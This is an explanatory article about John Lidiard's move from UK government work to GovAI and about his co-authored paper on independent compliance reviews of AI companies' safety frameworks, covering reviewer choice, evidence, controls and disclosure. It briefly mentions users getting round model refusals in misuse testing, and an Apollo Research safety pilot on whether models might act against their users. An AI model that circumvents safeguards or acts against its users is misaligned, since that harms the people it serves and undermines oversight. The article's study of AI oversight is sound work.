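# John Lidiard: From UK Government to AI Governance Research at GovAI

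## Who is John Lidiard, and how did he come to AI governance?

John Lidiard is a British policy researcher who worked for the UK government on digital technology and in 2025 joined the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation with an office in London. AI governance is the study and practice of the laws, institutions and company policies that steer how people build and use AI. Lidiard has published one paper in the field, with 13 co-authors. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) makes the case for letting an independent outsider check whether an AI company keeps to its own safety rules.

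Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety framework is a company's published policy for keeping severe risks from its frontier AI at an acceptable level. These risks are usually catastrophic, such as chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or people losing control of an AI system. The company typically sets thresholds beyond which a model would be too dangerous and commits to measures for staying below them. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published a framework by May 2025, according to a count that Homewood and colleagues take from METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

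### Government work and misuse evaluations

Almost everything public about Lidiard's earlier career comes from GovAI's *John Lidiard*, a three-sentence staff profile. He has a first degree in English from Oxford and a master's in international security from King's College London. In the UK government, he was a senior policy advisor on digital technology, and he "supported the delivery" of misuse evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). His stated focus at GovAI was UK AI policy. This record includes no philosophy degree or academic post.

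The profile has no dates or department name. Digital technology policy in Whitehall can cover anything from online safety to telecoms, so it is hard to tell how much time he spent on AI before the AISI work.

AISI is the part of the British government that tests the most capable AI models for serious dangers. It grew out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government first called it the AI Safety Institute and changed the name in February 2025. Lidiard's profile uses the newer name, but this doesn't help to date his work there, since GovAI could have applied it to something he did earlier. People move between AISI and GovAI fairly often. Lidiard went from AISI to GovAI, while others have gone the other way. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, helped to found and lead GovAI, according to GovAI's *Team* page, and some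 of GovAI's trainees and visiting researchers went to AISI in 2025.

A misuse evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. The tester starts from a harmful project, works out which steps a real attacker would find difficult, and measures how much the model helps with them. The tester might ask the model expert-level questions, set it a hacking task on a sealed-off network, or compare how far one group of novices gets with the model and another gets with only a web search. Safeguards also matter, because a model that could explain something dangerous may refuse to, and a determined user may find a way round the refusal.

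To turn a score on such a test into a level of risk, somebody has to estimate how many people would try to use the new ability and how often they would succeed. Luca Righetti, then a researcher at GovAI, worked through one case in December 2025, and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) summarises his work. He supposed that AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also enabled them to plan an attack. On those assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good forecasting record) reviewed his report and reached similar middle estimates, though with great uncertainty.

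Expert opinion has also been a poor substitute for testing. In another project GovAI describes, researchers asked specialists and forecasters about the biological capabilities of language models. The researchers found that models had already passed thresholds the experts had not expected until after 2030, so a government that relied on those forecasts would have been years late in responding.

There is no public record of which AISI evaluations Lidiard worked on, and "supported the delivery" could mean designing tests, running them, or organising the people who did. The paper he later co-wrote touches on the same subject. A company with a safety framework relies heavily on evaluations of this kind to decide whether a new model has reached one of its danger thresholds, and Homewood and colleagues use that decision as an example of a key area in which a company might have to show that it is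 following its own policy. Lidiard has not publicly explained why he moved from government into research, so there is little basis for presenting one job as the reason for the other.

### GovAI and the Research Scholar post

GovAI began about ten years ago, when the most impressive AI systems were "more or less toys", according to its director, Ben Garfinkel. Its stated aim is to help decision-makers in government, industry and civil society cope with the arrival of advanced AI. It publishes research for governments and companies, and it trains people to work in the field because it believes public bodies in particular lack expertise.

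Lidiard joined GovAI while it was growing fast. GovAI reports that in 2025 its full-time staff grew from around 30 to 40, its research team grew from 11 to 17, and its spending almost doubled to $11.9 million. That April it moved its UK office from Oxford to King's Cross in London. The funders it names are Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, and donors on two online giving platforms. None of the named funders is an AI company, but GovAI works closely with AI companies. Its researchers gave them feedback on their safety frameworks during 2025, so the people writing about how to check these frameworks had colleagues who were helping to shape them.

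Lidiard took a one-year visiting position at GovAI. The fullest description of the role is GovAI's *Research Scholar* advertisement for the July 2025 application round, which came after he had joined, so his own terms may have differed in places. The advertised contract runs for a fixed 12 months and GovAI does not renew it, but a scholar can apply for a longer post such as Research Fellow, which has a renewable two-year contract. A supervisor typically meets the scholar every week or two. The scholar also has a mentor, a research manager to turn to, and regular sessions where colleagues comment on unfinished work.

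Within that structure, scholars are free to write papers, produce analysis for policymakers, organise events or start a new organisation. GovAI sets no educational requirements and has hired people from government, industry and academic subjects including history, philosophy and computer science. A former government advisor with an English degree and some experience of AI testing would not have been an unusual applicant. Candidates submit a written application, complete a paid work test and sit two interviews.

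GovAI supported 15 Research Scholars in 2025, who covered subjects including UK AI policy. It also lent staff to outside bodies, including the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the government department responsible for AI policy. GovAI does not name these staff, and no evidence shows that Lidiard was one of them.

### When he joined and when he left

Lidiard joined GovAI in the first five months of 2025. GovAI names him as one of 11 new Research Scholars that year, and the compliance review paper, which came out in May, gives GovAI as his affiliation. He was still listed on GovAI's team page in August 2025.

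The end date is less certain. In June 2026 his online profile still described him as a Research Scholar. GovAI's *Team* page did not list him among its staff or outside affiliates on 19 or 26 November 2026. An oversight is unlikely, because GovAI was updating the page. Between those two dates, it changed the title of Zaheed Kara, another of the 2025 scholars, from Research Scholar to Research Fellow.

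Lidiard appears to have left GovAI by mid-November 2026. If he had the standard 12-month contract, it would have ended by about May 2026. His profile was still up in June, so in that case either he stayed a little longer or GovAI had not yet removed it. His departure was not publicly announced, and his next job is not documented.

Leaving after about a year would not be unusual. Of the 11 scholars who arrived in 2025, only Kara, Rebecca Hersman and Bhuvana Sudarshan were still on the staff list in late November 2026, and Amelia Michael had become an adjunct fellow. The other seven were no longer listed, including Aidan Homewood, the compliance review paper's lead author.

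### What he has published

The compliance review paper is the only publication found under Lidiard's name. He is fourth of its 14 authors, who come from GovAI and six other institutions, with at least one unaffiliated. Homewood is the first and corresponding author. The arguments belong to the whole group, and the author order doesn't show which of them, if any, started with Lidiard.

GovAI credits him with the same paper and nothing else in its list of work from 2025, which runs to 28 publications, reports and working papers and eight shorter pieces. One credit sounds meagre, but it compares well with the rest of his intake. Only four of the 11 new scholars appear in the list by name: Homewood twice, and Lidiard, Michael and Tom Reed once each. (Some of the others had arrived late in the year and had little time to publish anything.)

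All three publication headings on Lidiard's GovAI staff profile are empty. This is almost certainly an omission, because GovAI credits him elsewhere with a paper that it lists on Aidan Homewood's profile.

A second paper was on the way in 2025. Homewood and colleagues cite "Lidiard et al., forthcoming" for work on adequacy reviews, which assess whether a safety framework is good enough to contain the risks in the first place. The citation suggests that Lidiard was to be the lead author, which would have made the paper better evidence of his own thinking than the first. But Homewood and colleagues give no title for it and do not list it in their bibliography. No published version has turned up in the 19 months since, and GovAI does not include it among its 2025 outputs. The group may have dropped it, may still be working on it, or may have published it under another title with a different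 first author. GovAI's plans for 2026 still included research in the same general area, on auditing frontier AI developers.

It is odder that no publication by Lidiard has been found on UK AI policy, his stated focus. GovAI published a long report on the subject in 2025, by Oliver Ritchie, Markus Anderljung and Tom Rachman. *From Turing to Tomorrow* traces the history of the UK's approach and proposes a flexible regulator for advanced AI.

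Lidiard quite possibly spent much of his year on work that carries no byline. GovAI tells applicants that some of its most impactful scholars did most of their work outside traditional research, and its 2025 programme included plenty of such activity related to the UK. In September it held a closed roundtable with the British Foreign Policy Group on the UK's place in international AI. The 10 to 15 experts met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. In November the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke at a GovAI event on the two years since the Bletchley summit. No document connects Lidiard with either event, or with any particular advice to government during his time at GovAI.

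## Why have an outsider check a company against its own safety framework?

When an AI company publishes a safety framework, it makes promises that hardly anyone can check. It might promise to test its models every few months, or to hold back a release until certain safeguards work. Almost all the evidence of whether it keeps these promises is inside the company. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026), outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether the leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Many insiders can't judge much better, because an engineer sees only one team's work and a board member sees only what executives choose to report.

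Outsiders sometimes catch a lapse. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document where developers normally publish them. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, gives this example in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anybody could notice that lapse because model cards are public, but people outside a company would probably never know if it skipped an internal test. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts, says that implementation of the frameworks "can be mixed".

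Homewood and colleagues propose having an independent reviewer check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They compared ways of doing this, using research on auditing and the practice of industries such as finance, nuclear power and cybersecurity, but did not test a review on a real company. Their evidence is therefore by analogy, and its strength depends on how closely frontier AI companies resemble companies in those industries.

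### What a review could achieve

The authors expect reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely. A reviewer can find gaps and suggest how to close them, and people may take more care if they know somebody will check. They cite studies of how audits affect misreporting and whether people work differently when they expect an audit. These findings may not apply well to safety frameworks, because financial auditors work from accounting standards that took decades to develop, and nothing as settled exists for safety frameworks. The authors acknowledge that staff may change their habits only around the time of a scheduled review.

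Reviews could also provide assurance, which means justified confidence for people who cannot check a claim themselves. Outside the company, these people include governments, business customers, investors and insurers. The paper draws on a long record of companies paying accountants to vouch for them, including research on American private firms, which often choose how much scrutiny to buy. But outsiders gain no assurance if the company keeps the whole review secret.

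The company's own leaders and staff need assurance too. A director who approves a new model relies on other people to carry out procedures, and a review could show whether they do. This is perhaps the easiest benefit to believe in, since it does not depend on publicity.

An internal team could do some of the same work, and might understand the company better. The paper presents internal and outside reviews as complements, because employees may lack an outsider's independence and experience of managing risk. Few companies seem to have much of an internal check in place. SaferAI gave seven of the 12 frameworks it studied, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, a score of zero for internal audit.

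A company that volunteers for a review probably already takes its framework fairly seriously, so evidence from volunteers could overstate how much a review would change a reluctant company.

### What could go wrong

A reviewer who learns how a company protects its models could leak the information or lose it to a hacker. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They also cite the 2019 breach at Capital One, an American bank, in which a former employee of the bank's cloud provider obtained data on about 100 million people in the United States. These examples show that outside access carries risk, but they concern third parties in general and give little idea of how often auditors cause a leak. The proposed precautions are fairly ordinary, such as blacking out sensitive passages, making reviewers read documents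 on the company's premises, and logging what they open. These steps take time, and heavy redaction could hide what a reviewer needs to see.

The objection that a review takes too much money and staff time is weaker. The authors suggest agreeing on expectations at the start and doing an internal review first, so that the company fixes obvious problems before the outsiders arrive. The fee is unlikely to matter much to a company that spends billions on computing, but the time of the few people who understand its safety work might.

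The reviewer could also reach the wrong answer. Wrongly finding a breach (a "false negative" in the paper) brings the company undeserved bad publicity. Wrongly finding the company compliant (a "false positive") is more dangerous, since it gives the company and everyone else a false sense of security.

Reviewers have a financial reason to make the more dangerous mistake. Auditors want to keep large clients, and a small firm may depend on one client for much of its income. Homewood and colleagues suggest giving reviewers enough information, making sure they have the right expertise, and avoiding those that sell the company other services. Better information and expertise would reduce honest mistakes. Avoiding reviewers that also sell consulting or model evaluations would remove one conflict of interest, although the evaluation firms that know frontier AI best often have relationships with these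 companies already. These measures would still leave reviewers with a financial reason to be lenient, because the company would choose and pay the reviewer and could hire a more lenient one next time.

The paper's best answer is that auditors have a reason to protect their reputations, because companies usually want a well-regarded auditor. That helps only if people eventually discover that an auditor passed a company it should have failed. With safety frameworks, that discovery might never come, or might come after a serious accident. A stronger remedy would be for someone other than the company to appoint the reviewer, or for the company to sign a multi-year contract that it could not cancel over a bad report. The paper lists neither among its remedies for false results.

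Even an honest reviewer will struggle to check a vague promise. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, described its own risk thresholds as "speculative", and it is hard to say whether a company has respected a threshold that keeps changing. Anthropic's 2025 framework said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making certain decisions, a line it satisfies whether or not it asks anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend if-then commitments, where the company names in advance the event that will oblige it to act. They also suggest that reviewers list every commitment that was too unclear to check. This would be easy, and useful even if the rest of the review achieved little.

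Some companies have instead weakened the wording of their commitments. SaferAI compared two versions of xAI's framework from 2025 and found that the company had changed "would" to "may" throughout. Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe, but in the next version of its framework it said only that it may update them "if deemed necessary". The companies' practices may not have changed, as SaferAI points out, but a reviewer would have fewer firm commitments to hold them to.

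Employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, think that speaking up is pointless, or worry about breaking confidentiality agreements. They might also worry that a written record of a known danger would make the company liable in court. Homewood and colleagues cite an experiment with internal auditors as evidence that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share the reward. They suggest that a model release or a rise in the company's value could have a similar effect. Their remedies, which all seem worth doing, include anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear explanation of what staff may legally disclose.

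They also propose bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance, which could backfire. If staff lose money when a reviewer finds a problem, they have another reason to hide it. A bonus for reporting problems would be safer.

### Compliance and adequacy

Suppose a company promises to ask each new model ten questions about making a dangerous virus, and to release the model only if it gets fewer than eight right. The model gets seven right and the company releases it. A compliance review would find that the company had kept its promise. An adequacy review would assess whether ten questions are enough to detect the danger, and whether a model that gets seven right is safe to release.

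Homewood and colleagues deal only with compliance. They left adequacy to Lidiard's planned second paper, which does not seem to have come out.

Checking only compliance could encourage companies to promise less. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards, but the August version dropped that commitment. A reviewer assessing compliance that September would have had one less commitment to check, so xAI could have passed more easily.

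GovAI could build on an earlier attempt at judging adequacy. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 more specific indicators. One criterion, credibility, is how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. The grader looks for a plausible argument that the company's tests and safeguards would achieve this, and then for evidence and expert agreement to support that argument. Another, robustness, covers safety margins and backup measures in case a test misses something. The other five concern how likely the company is to follow the framework and how easily outsiders can scrutinise it.

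The rubric treats these questions separately. It says a framework with an F for credibility and robustness but an A for everything else "would not be praiseworthy". It recommends expert reviews of whether a framework would work, plus regular audits, effectively compliance reviews, of whether the company has implemented it. But it illustrates its grades only with hypothetical frameworks, and it anticipates that different graders will disagree.

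SaferAI went further and scored 12 real frameworks against 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths from a biological attack. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest standard, and gave less credit for phrases such as "we may consider". They combined the scores, giving more weight to more important criteria.

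| Area | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Anthropic came top overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI on 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The final column gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best framework on every criterion. A typical company could therefore triple its score by adopting commitments its competitors have already published. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where the imaginary company scores only 39%. For instance, no company set a meaningful numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

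These scores call for some caution. SaferAI describes its standard as aspirational, and it scored Anthropic's framework from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Scores also depend on the choice of evidence. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI attributes the difference to its focus on explicit written commitments.

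SaferAI checked whether a framework contains a commitment, without judging whether the commitment is adequate. A company could earn a high mark for defining a danger threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model. A full adequacy review would need internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work. SaferAI's method also cannot distinguish a careful company with a thin framework from a careless one with an impressive one. A compliance review could at least expose the careless company.

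The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) critiques five published frameworks without scoring them. It concludes that the companies have no adequate strategy for catastrophic risk and that their stated measures leave "dangerous gaps". That is a much harsher verdict than a middling score, and there is no agreed test to settle who is right. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) links the lack of a stable scientific consensus to how fast the technology is changing.

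Two competent reviewers judging whether the same framework is adequate could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Reviewers checking compliance might also disagree, but they would at least be working from the same list of promises. This is a good practical reason to start with compliance, provided nobody treats a finding of compliance as proof that the company's models are safe.

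## How would a compliance review be carried out?

A company that wants a compliance review has to decide who does it, what the reviewers can see, how they judge compliance, who hears the result, what happens if the company fails, and when to repeat it. Homewood and colleagues set out the options for each decision. They are writing for companies that volunteer, so the company makes all six decisions itself, including the ones that determine how hard the review is to pass.

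### Who does the review?

The paper compares six types of firm. One is the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte). AI evaluation firms, such as METR and Apollo Research, test frontier models. AI audit firms, such as BABL AI, mostly check products that other companies build on top of those models. The other three are consulting firms, security audit firms and law firms.

| Type of firm | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
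|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, and METR is one of the institutions they come from. Still, the main contrast between the Big Four and evaluation firms is believable. Big Four firms audited every S&P 500 company in 2017 and also work for banks and defence clients, but they have little experience of frontier AI. Evaluation firms have that experience, but they had never done a compliance review when the paper came out.

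The paper suggests pairing an accounting firm with an AI evaluation firm. The accountants could request the records, check them and write up the findings, while the evaluation firm checked, for example, whether a test of a model's hacking ability was the one the company had promised in its framework. The company could hire the firms separately, hire them as a consortium, or hire one firm that subcontracts to the other. The last option is probably the simplest, since Big Four firms often subcontract to specialists. Any of these arrangements costs more to set up than a review by one firm, and can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. There could also still be a conflict of interest, since a leading AI company may already be paying the evaluation firm it wants to use.

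Law firms have an unusual advantage because, in many jurisdictions, attorney-client privilege can protect their findings from disclosure in court. Staff who worry about creating legal liability might speak more freely, but the company would also have a reason to keep the findings secret.

Some of the ratings now look dated. KPMG launched new AI assurance services in September 2025 (Bramwell, 2025, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*), but these are for organisations that use AI and may not teach the firm much about building frontier models. METR (2026) has reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. This gave it experience of judging a company's argument about danger, but that work is closer to an adequacy review than a compliance review. Accenture, one of the paper's examples of a consulting firm, will place evaluators inside Anthropic. Part of their job could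 be to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

The rating for evaluation firms' reputation may also be too high. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long been involved in AI safety. A government or customer who shares their concern might trust an accountant's signature more.

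The case for combining the two kinds of expertise has held up better. Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that AI assurance needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, though she runs a firm that sells assurance and so has an interest in saying that assurance professionals are needed. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the American accountants' body AICPA has also teamed up with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company on a certification. That certification, however, concerns the business risks of AI systems and agents.

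### What can the reviewer see?

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds:

- **Structural** evidence is about how the company intends to govern itself, such as organisation charts and board minutes.
- **Procedural** evidence is about how it puts its policies into practice, such as written procedures and approval emails.
- **Operational** evidence is about what people do from day to day, such as staff interviews and walkthroughs, where the reviewer follows a task from start to finish.
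- **Technical** evidence comes from the models and the systems around them, such as test results and system logs.

Suppose a framework requires a senior manager to read the safety test results before approving a release. Reviewers could use an organisation chart to confirm that the manager exists and an approval email to confirm that she signed. In an interview, a member of her team might mention that she signed before the tests had finished. The reviewers could then check this against the system logs, which record when each test ended.

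A deeper review usually exposes more secrets. Senior staff can hand over most structural documents without giving the reviewer access to a live system. Emails and request tickets may contain personal data or trade secrets, and a walkthrough can reveal how the company's security works. Access to the inside of a model carries the greatest risk, because somebody could steal or misuse the model. According to the paper, safe access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, still needs better privacy technology.

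The four kinds of evidence are only a rough guide to confidentiality. The authors rate board minutes as more confidential than written procedures, and technical evidence includes access to models, many of which anyone can already use through a public interface. A company would do better to decide source by source. It should also be wary of some of the ratings. The authors rate internal reports as low in confidentiality, even though these can include experimental results and details of incidents. That seems wrong for a report on, for example, how a model helped with a biological weapon.

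Giving the reviewer too little access can also weaken the review. In December 2026, Apollo Research said that OpenAI had narrowed a four-month safety pilot and that the limits could prevent a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The pilot was about whether models might act against their users, but a compliance reviewer could also be left unable to reach a definitive finding.

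Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. If he is right, a few staff interviews may be more useful than a large archive. Interviews are also much less of a security risk than access to the model.

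### How does the reviewer judge compliance?

The simplest method is to grade each promise as the company wrote it. The reviewer can mark it pass or fail, use a middle grade such as "partially compliant", or state how confident they are that the company complied. This takes few resources, and outsiders can easily match the grades to the published framework. But reviewers can interpret a vague promise differently. If the promise is to "solicit internal and external feedback" on a report, one reviewer might accept a single email to a friendly professor and another might not.

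A control framework makes the company's commitments more concrete. A control is a specific policy, process or technical measure that changes a risk and can be checked. The company starts with a commitment and sets an objective, which states what must be true for the commitment to be met. It then lists the controls that support the objective, adds any that are missing, and puts them into practice before the review. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective and reports any that are absent or don't work as described.

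Finance and technology companies already use controls widely, so there are standards to copy. The drawbacks are the cost of writing controls and the risk that rigid ones may not suit a new danger. The company also has an incentive to write controls it knows it will pass. The paper suggests that a professional services firm could help design them. The company should then hire a different firm for the review because, as Desai points out, a firm's objectivity is doubtful when it assesses controls it helped design.

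The remaining method is to rate how mature each process is. The authors adapt a scale from the Institute of Internal Auditors and apply it to an imagined promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities:

1. **Reactive:** the company makes few forecasts or none.
2. **Repeatable:** it has a written process and repeats it, for example every quarter.
3. **Defined and managed:** it follows a full process consistently, and managers use the forecasts when they prepare for new risks.
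4. **Sustained:** it measures the accuracy of its forecasts, brings in outside feedback and updates forecasts when new information arrives.
5. **Optimised:** its forecasts are consistently as good as a superforecaster's, and the reviewer can reproduce the accuracy scores.

Companies often aim for maturity level three, since few processes need to be perfect. A company that reaches its target level counts as compliant with the related promise. Maturity ratings give staff a better idea of what to improve, but they require a description of several levels for every process. None of the paper's three suggested packages includes them, because a compliance review only needs the level that counts as a pass.

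### Who hears the result, and what happens next?

A company can say nothing about the review, announce that it took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its plans for fixing any problems. Saying nothing gives the public no assurance, but it may make staff more candid, and it stops hackers from learning which outside firm holds the company's information.

Announcing a review without its findings is common elsewhere. Technology companies advertise their security certificates but show the full audit reports only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. Nuclear plants can say that the World Association of Nuclear Operators has reviewed them, but the results stay private. For a safety framework, an announcement alone would be worth very little, because under the paper's proposal the company would decide whether to include the result and could advertise a review it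 had failed.

A summary is more useful, especially if the reviewer writes it, because a company could leave out the worst findings. A detailed report would put more pressure on the company but would need redactions. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions in audits of AI companies would be a political and commercial matter. One sensible compromise is to give governments a fuller version in confidence. Governments could then tell the public whether the summary was fair, although companies might tell a reviewer less if they knew officials would read the report.

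The company must also decide whether to pause any of its work after a bad result. It could carry on as normal, pause certain actions until it complies in key areas, or pause them until it complies in every area. These actions might include training a model, using it internally or releasing it. The company would name them, and any key areas, before the review.

Homewood and colleagues leave a large loophole by letting the company select the findings it agrees with before it decides where it has failed to comply. Managers under commercial pressure to release a model could dispute a finding that would delay it. Even if they accept the finding, they have a reason to choose the quickest fix. It would be safer to let the reviewer's finding stand unless an independent board committee overturned it, and to have the reviewer check the fix before the pause ends.

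A company can hold reviews whenever it likes, at fixed intervals, or when prompted by an event such as a planned release or a serious incident. Choosing its own dates is convenient, but it lets the company wait until it expects to pass. Fixed intervals prevent that, though staff may behave better just before the reviewer arrives. Tying a review to a release encourages this better behavior when the risk is high, but it could delay the release, and a company with many models might face one review after another.

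A compliance review needs an end date as well as a start date. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, six AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### Three packages

The authors combine the options into three packages. In the table, "key stakeholders" means business customers, industry bodies and relevant parts of government.

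| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and evaluation firm | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural, procedural and staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Assessment | Framework as written | A few controls | Detailed set of controls |
| Disclosure | Announce the review | Publish the overall result; give key stakeholders a summary | Publish a summary; give key stakeholders more detail |
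| Delays | None | Until compliant in a few key areas | Until compliant in more key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Companies can mix the columns, but some combinations make little sense. A control framework is a poor fit for a review of structural documents, because a reviewer cannot tell from an organisation chart whether an engineer followed an emergency procedure. Such a review also wouldn't need an evaluation firm, since accountants can read board minutes. And a company cannot sensibly delay a release until it complies in a key area if the reviewer has given it only a vague overall grade.

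A company's future plans also matter. If it eventually wants detailed controls, it can start with a few and add more, whereas grading the framework as written would give it less to build on.

Homewood and colleagues think a leading company could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious package in its first review. That seems right, although they don't estimate the cost. The minimalist package requires so little that almost any large company could manage it. An example helps show whether it is worth doing.

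### An invented example

Suppose a company releases a model in January. Its safety case, the argument that the model is safe enough, relies on the model being unable to run software by itself. In June the company releases an update that lets the model do this, and nobody revises the safety case. The scenario is invented, but the objective and the five controls come from a mock example in the paper. The objective is that the safety case stays accurate after release.

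| Control | In place? |
|---|---|
| Two staff members monitor the safety case | Yes |
| The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents | Yes |
| Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback | Yes |
| Staff review the threat model (who might cause harm, and how) every quarter | No |
| Staff meet to check the safety case after each release | No |

The company has three of the five controls, but the two it lacks would have made it look for the problem in June. The escalation protocol and feedback system help only once somebody notices a problem, and the two monitors have no scheduled time to reread the safety case.

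The minimalist review would probably miss this. A Big Four firm would see the monitors' names on an organisation chart and perhaps find board minutes approving the original safety case. It might learn more from an executive or an earlier internal review, both of which count as structural sources. Otherwise it would probably pass the company or say it could not tell. The company would then announce, without delaying anything, that an independent review had taken place.

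The more ambitious review has a good chance of finding the gap, provided the company's short list of controls includes at least one of the two that are missing. The reviewers would ask for notes from the quarterly meetings and find none, and a monitor might admit in an interview that nobody had discussed the June update. The public would see only the overall result, which could still be a pass if the company did well elsewhere. Business customers and officials might find the problem in their private summary. The next release would be delayed only if the company had already named keeping safety cases up to date as a key area.

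With the comprehensive package, the list would probably include all five controls, but random testing could still miss gaps. If the reviewers picked three of the five, they would have a 10% chance of missing both gaps, a 60% chance of finding only one and a 30% chance of finding both. Checking all five would be an easy improvement. The specialists could also test the updated model and show that the safety case was now wrong, which is much more serious than a missed meeting. A summary of the findings would be public, and a delay would be more likely because the company would have named more key areas.

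Even then, the company could hold both meetings the following week and turn each "no" into a "yes". Under the paper's yes-or-no scoring, a ten-minute chat about threats would count the same as a careful two-day review. It would be harder to do well on a maturity rating so quickly, since level three requires the company to follow the process consistently.

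## Have companies and lawmakers taken up outside reviews?

Frontier AI companies have given outsiders much more access since May 2025, but there is still no public example of a completed compliance review. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews when Homewood and colleagues published their paper that month, and neither company appears to have withdrawn its promise. Most of the outside work announced since then assesses how dangerous a company's models are rather than whether the company does what it said it would.

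### The two early promises

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic repeats its promise to commission a third party, about once a year, to review whether it followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer might check that the chief executive approved a risk report without checking whether the report was right.

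The commitment doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result of a review, or even to say that one took place. It calls for roughly one review a year, so Anthropic should have commissioned at least one since May 2025, and may have done so privately. But if the company says nothing, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it has kept the commitment, and announcing a review would be easy.

An older self-assessment gives some idea of what a reviewer might find. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal. They sound minor, but readers had to trust the company that the list was complete.

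G42 (2025) promised independent audits when it launched its framework that February. Eight months later, G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) still said that the company "will conduct annual external governance audits to ensure compliance". It describes no completed audit. The report lists external auditing as one of 23 initiatives and says only that many are under way and the rest will follow. An audit could have happened since then. If G42 hires an auditor, it should probably avoid SaferAI and METR, since both helped write the framework.

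### More access, for a different purpose

Anthropic has done more to open up its risk assessments. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report explaining the dangers of its models and why it is going ahead with them. Anthropic says it will work towards having outsiders review these reports. They would see a nearly unredacted version and publish comments on the reasoning, the level of risk and whether the public redactions were justified. Such a review would be much closer to an adequacy review than a compliance review.

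Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its board. Requiring the trust's approval makes it harder for managers to pick a lenient reviewer, a problem the 2025 paper did not really solve.

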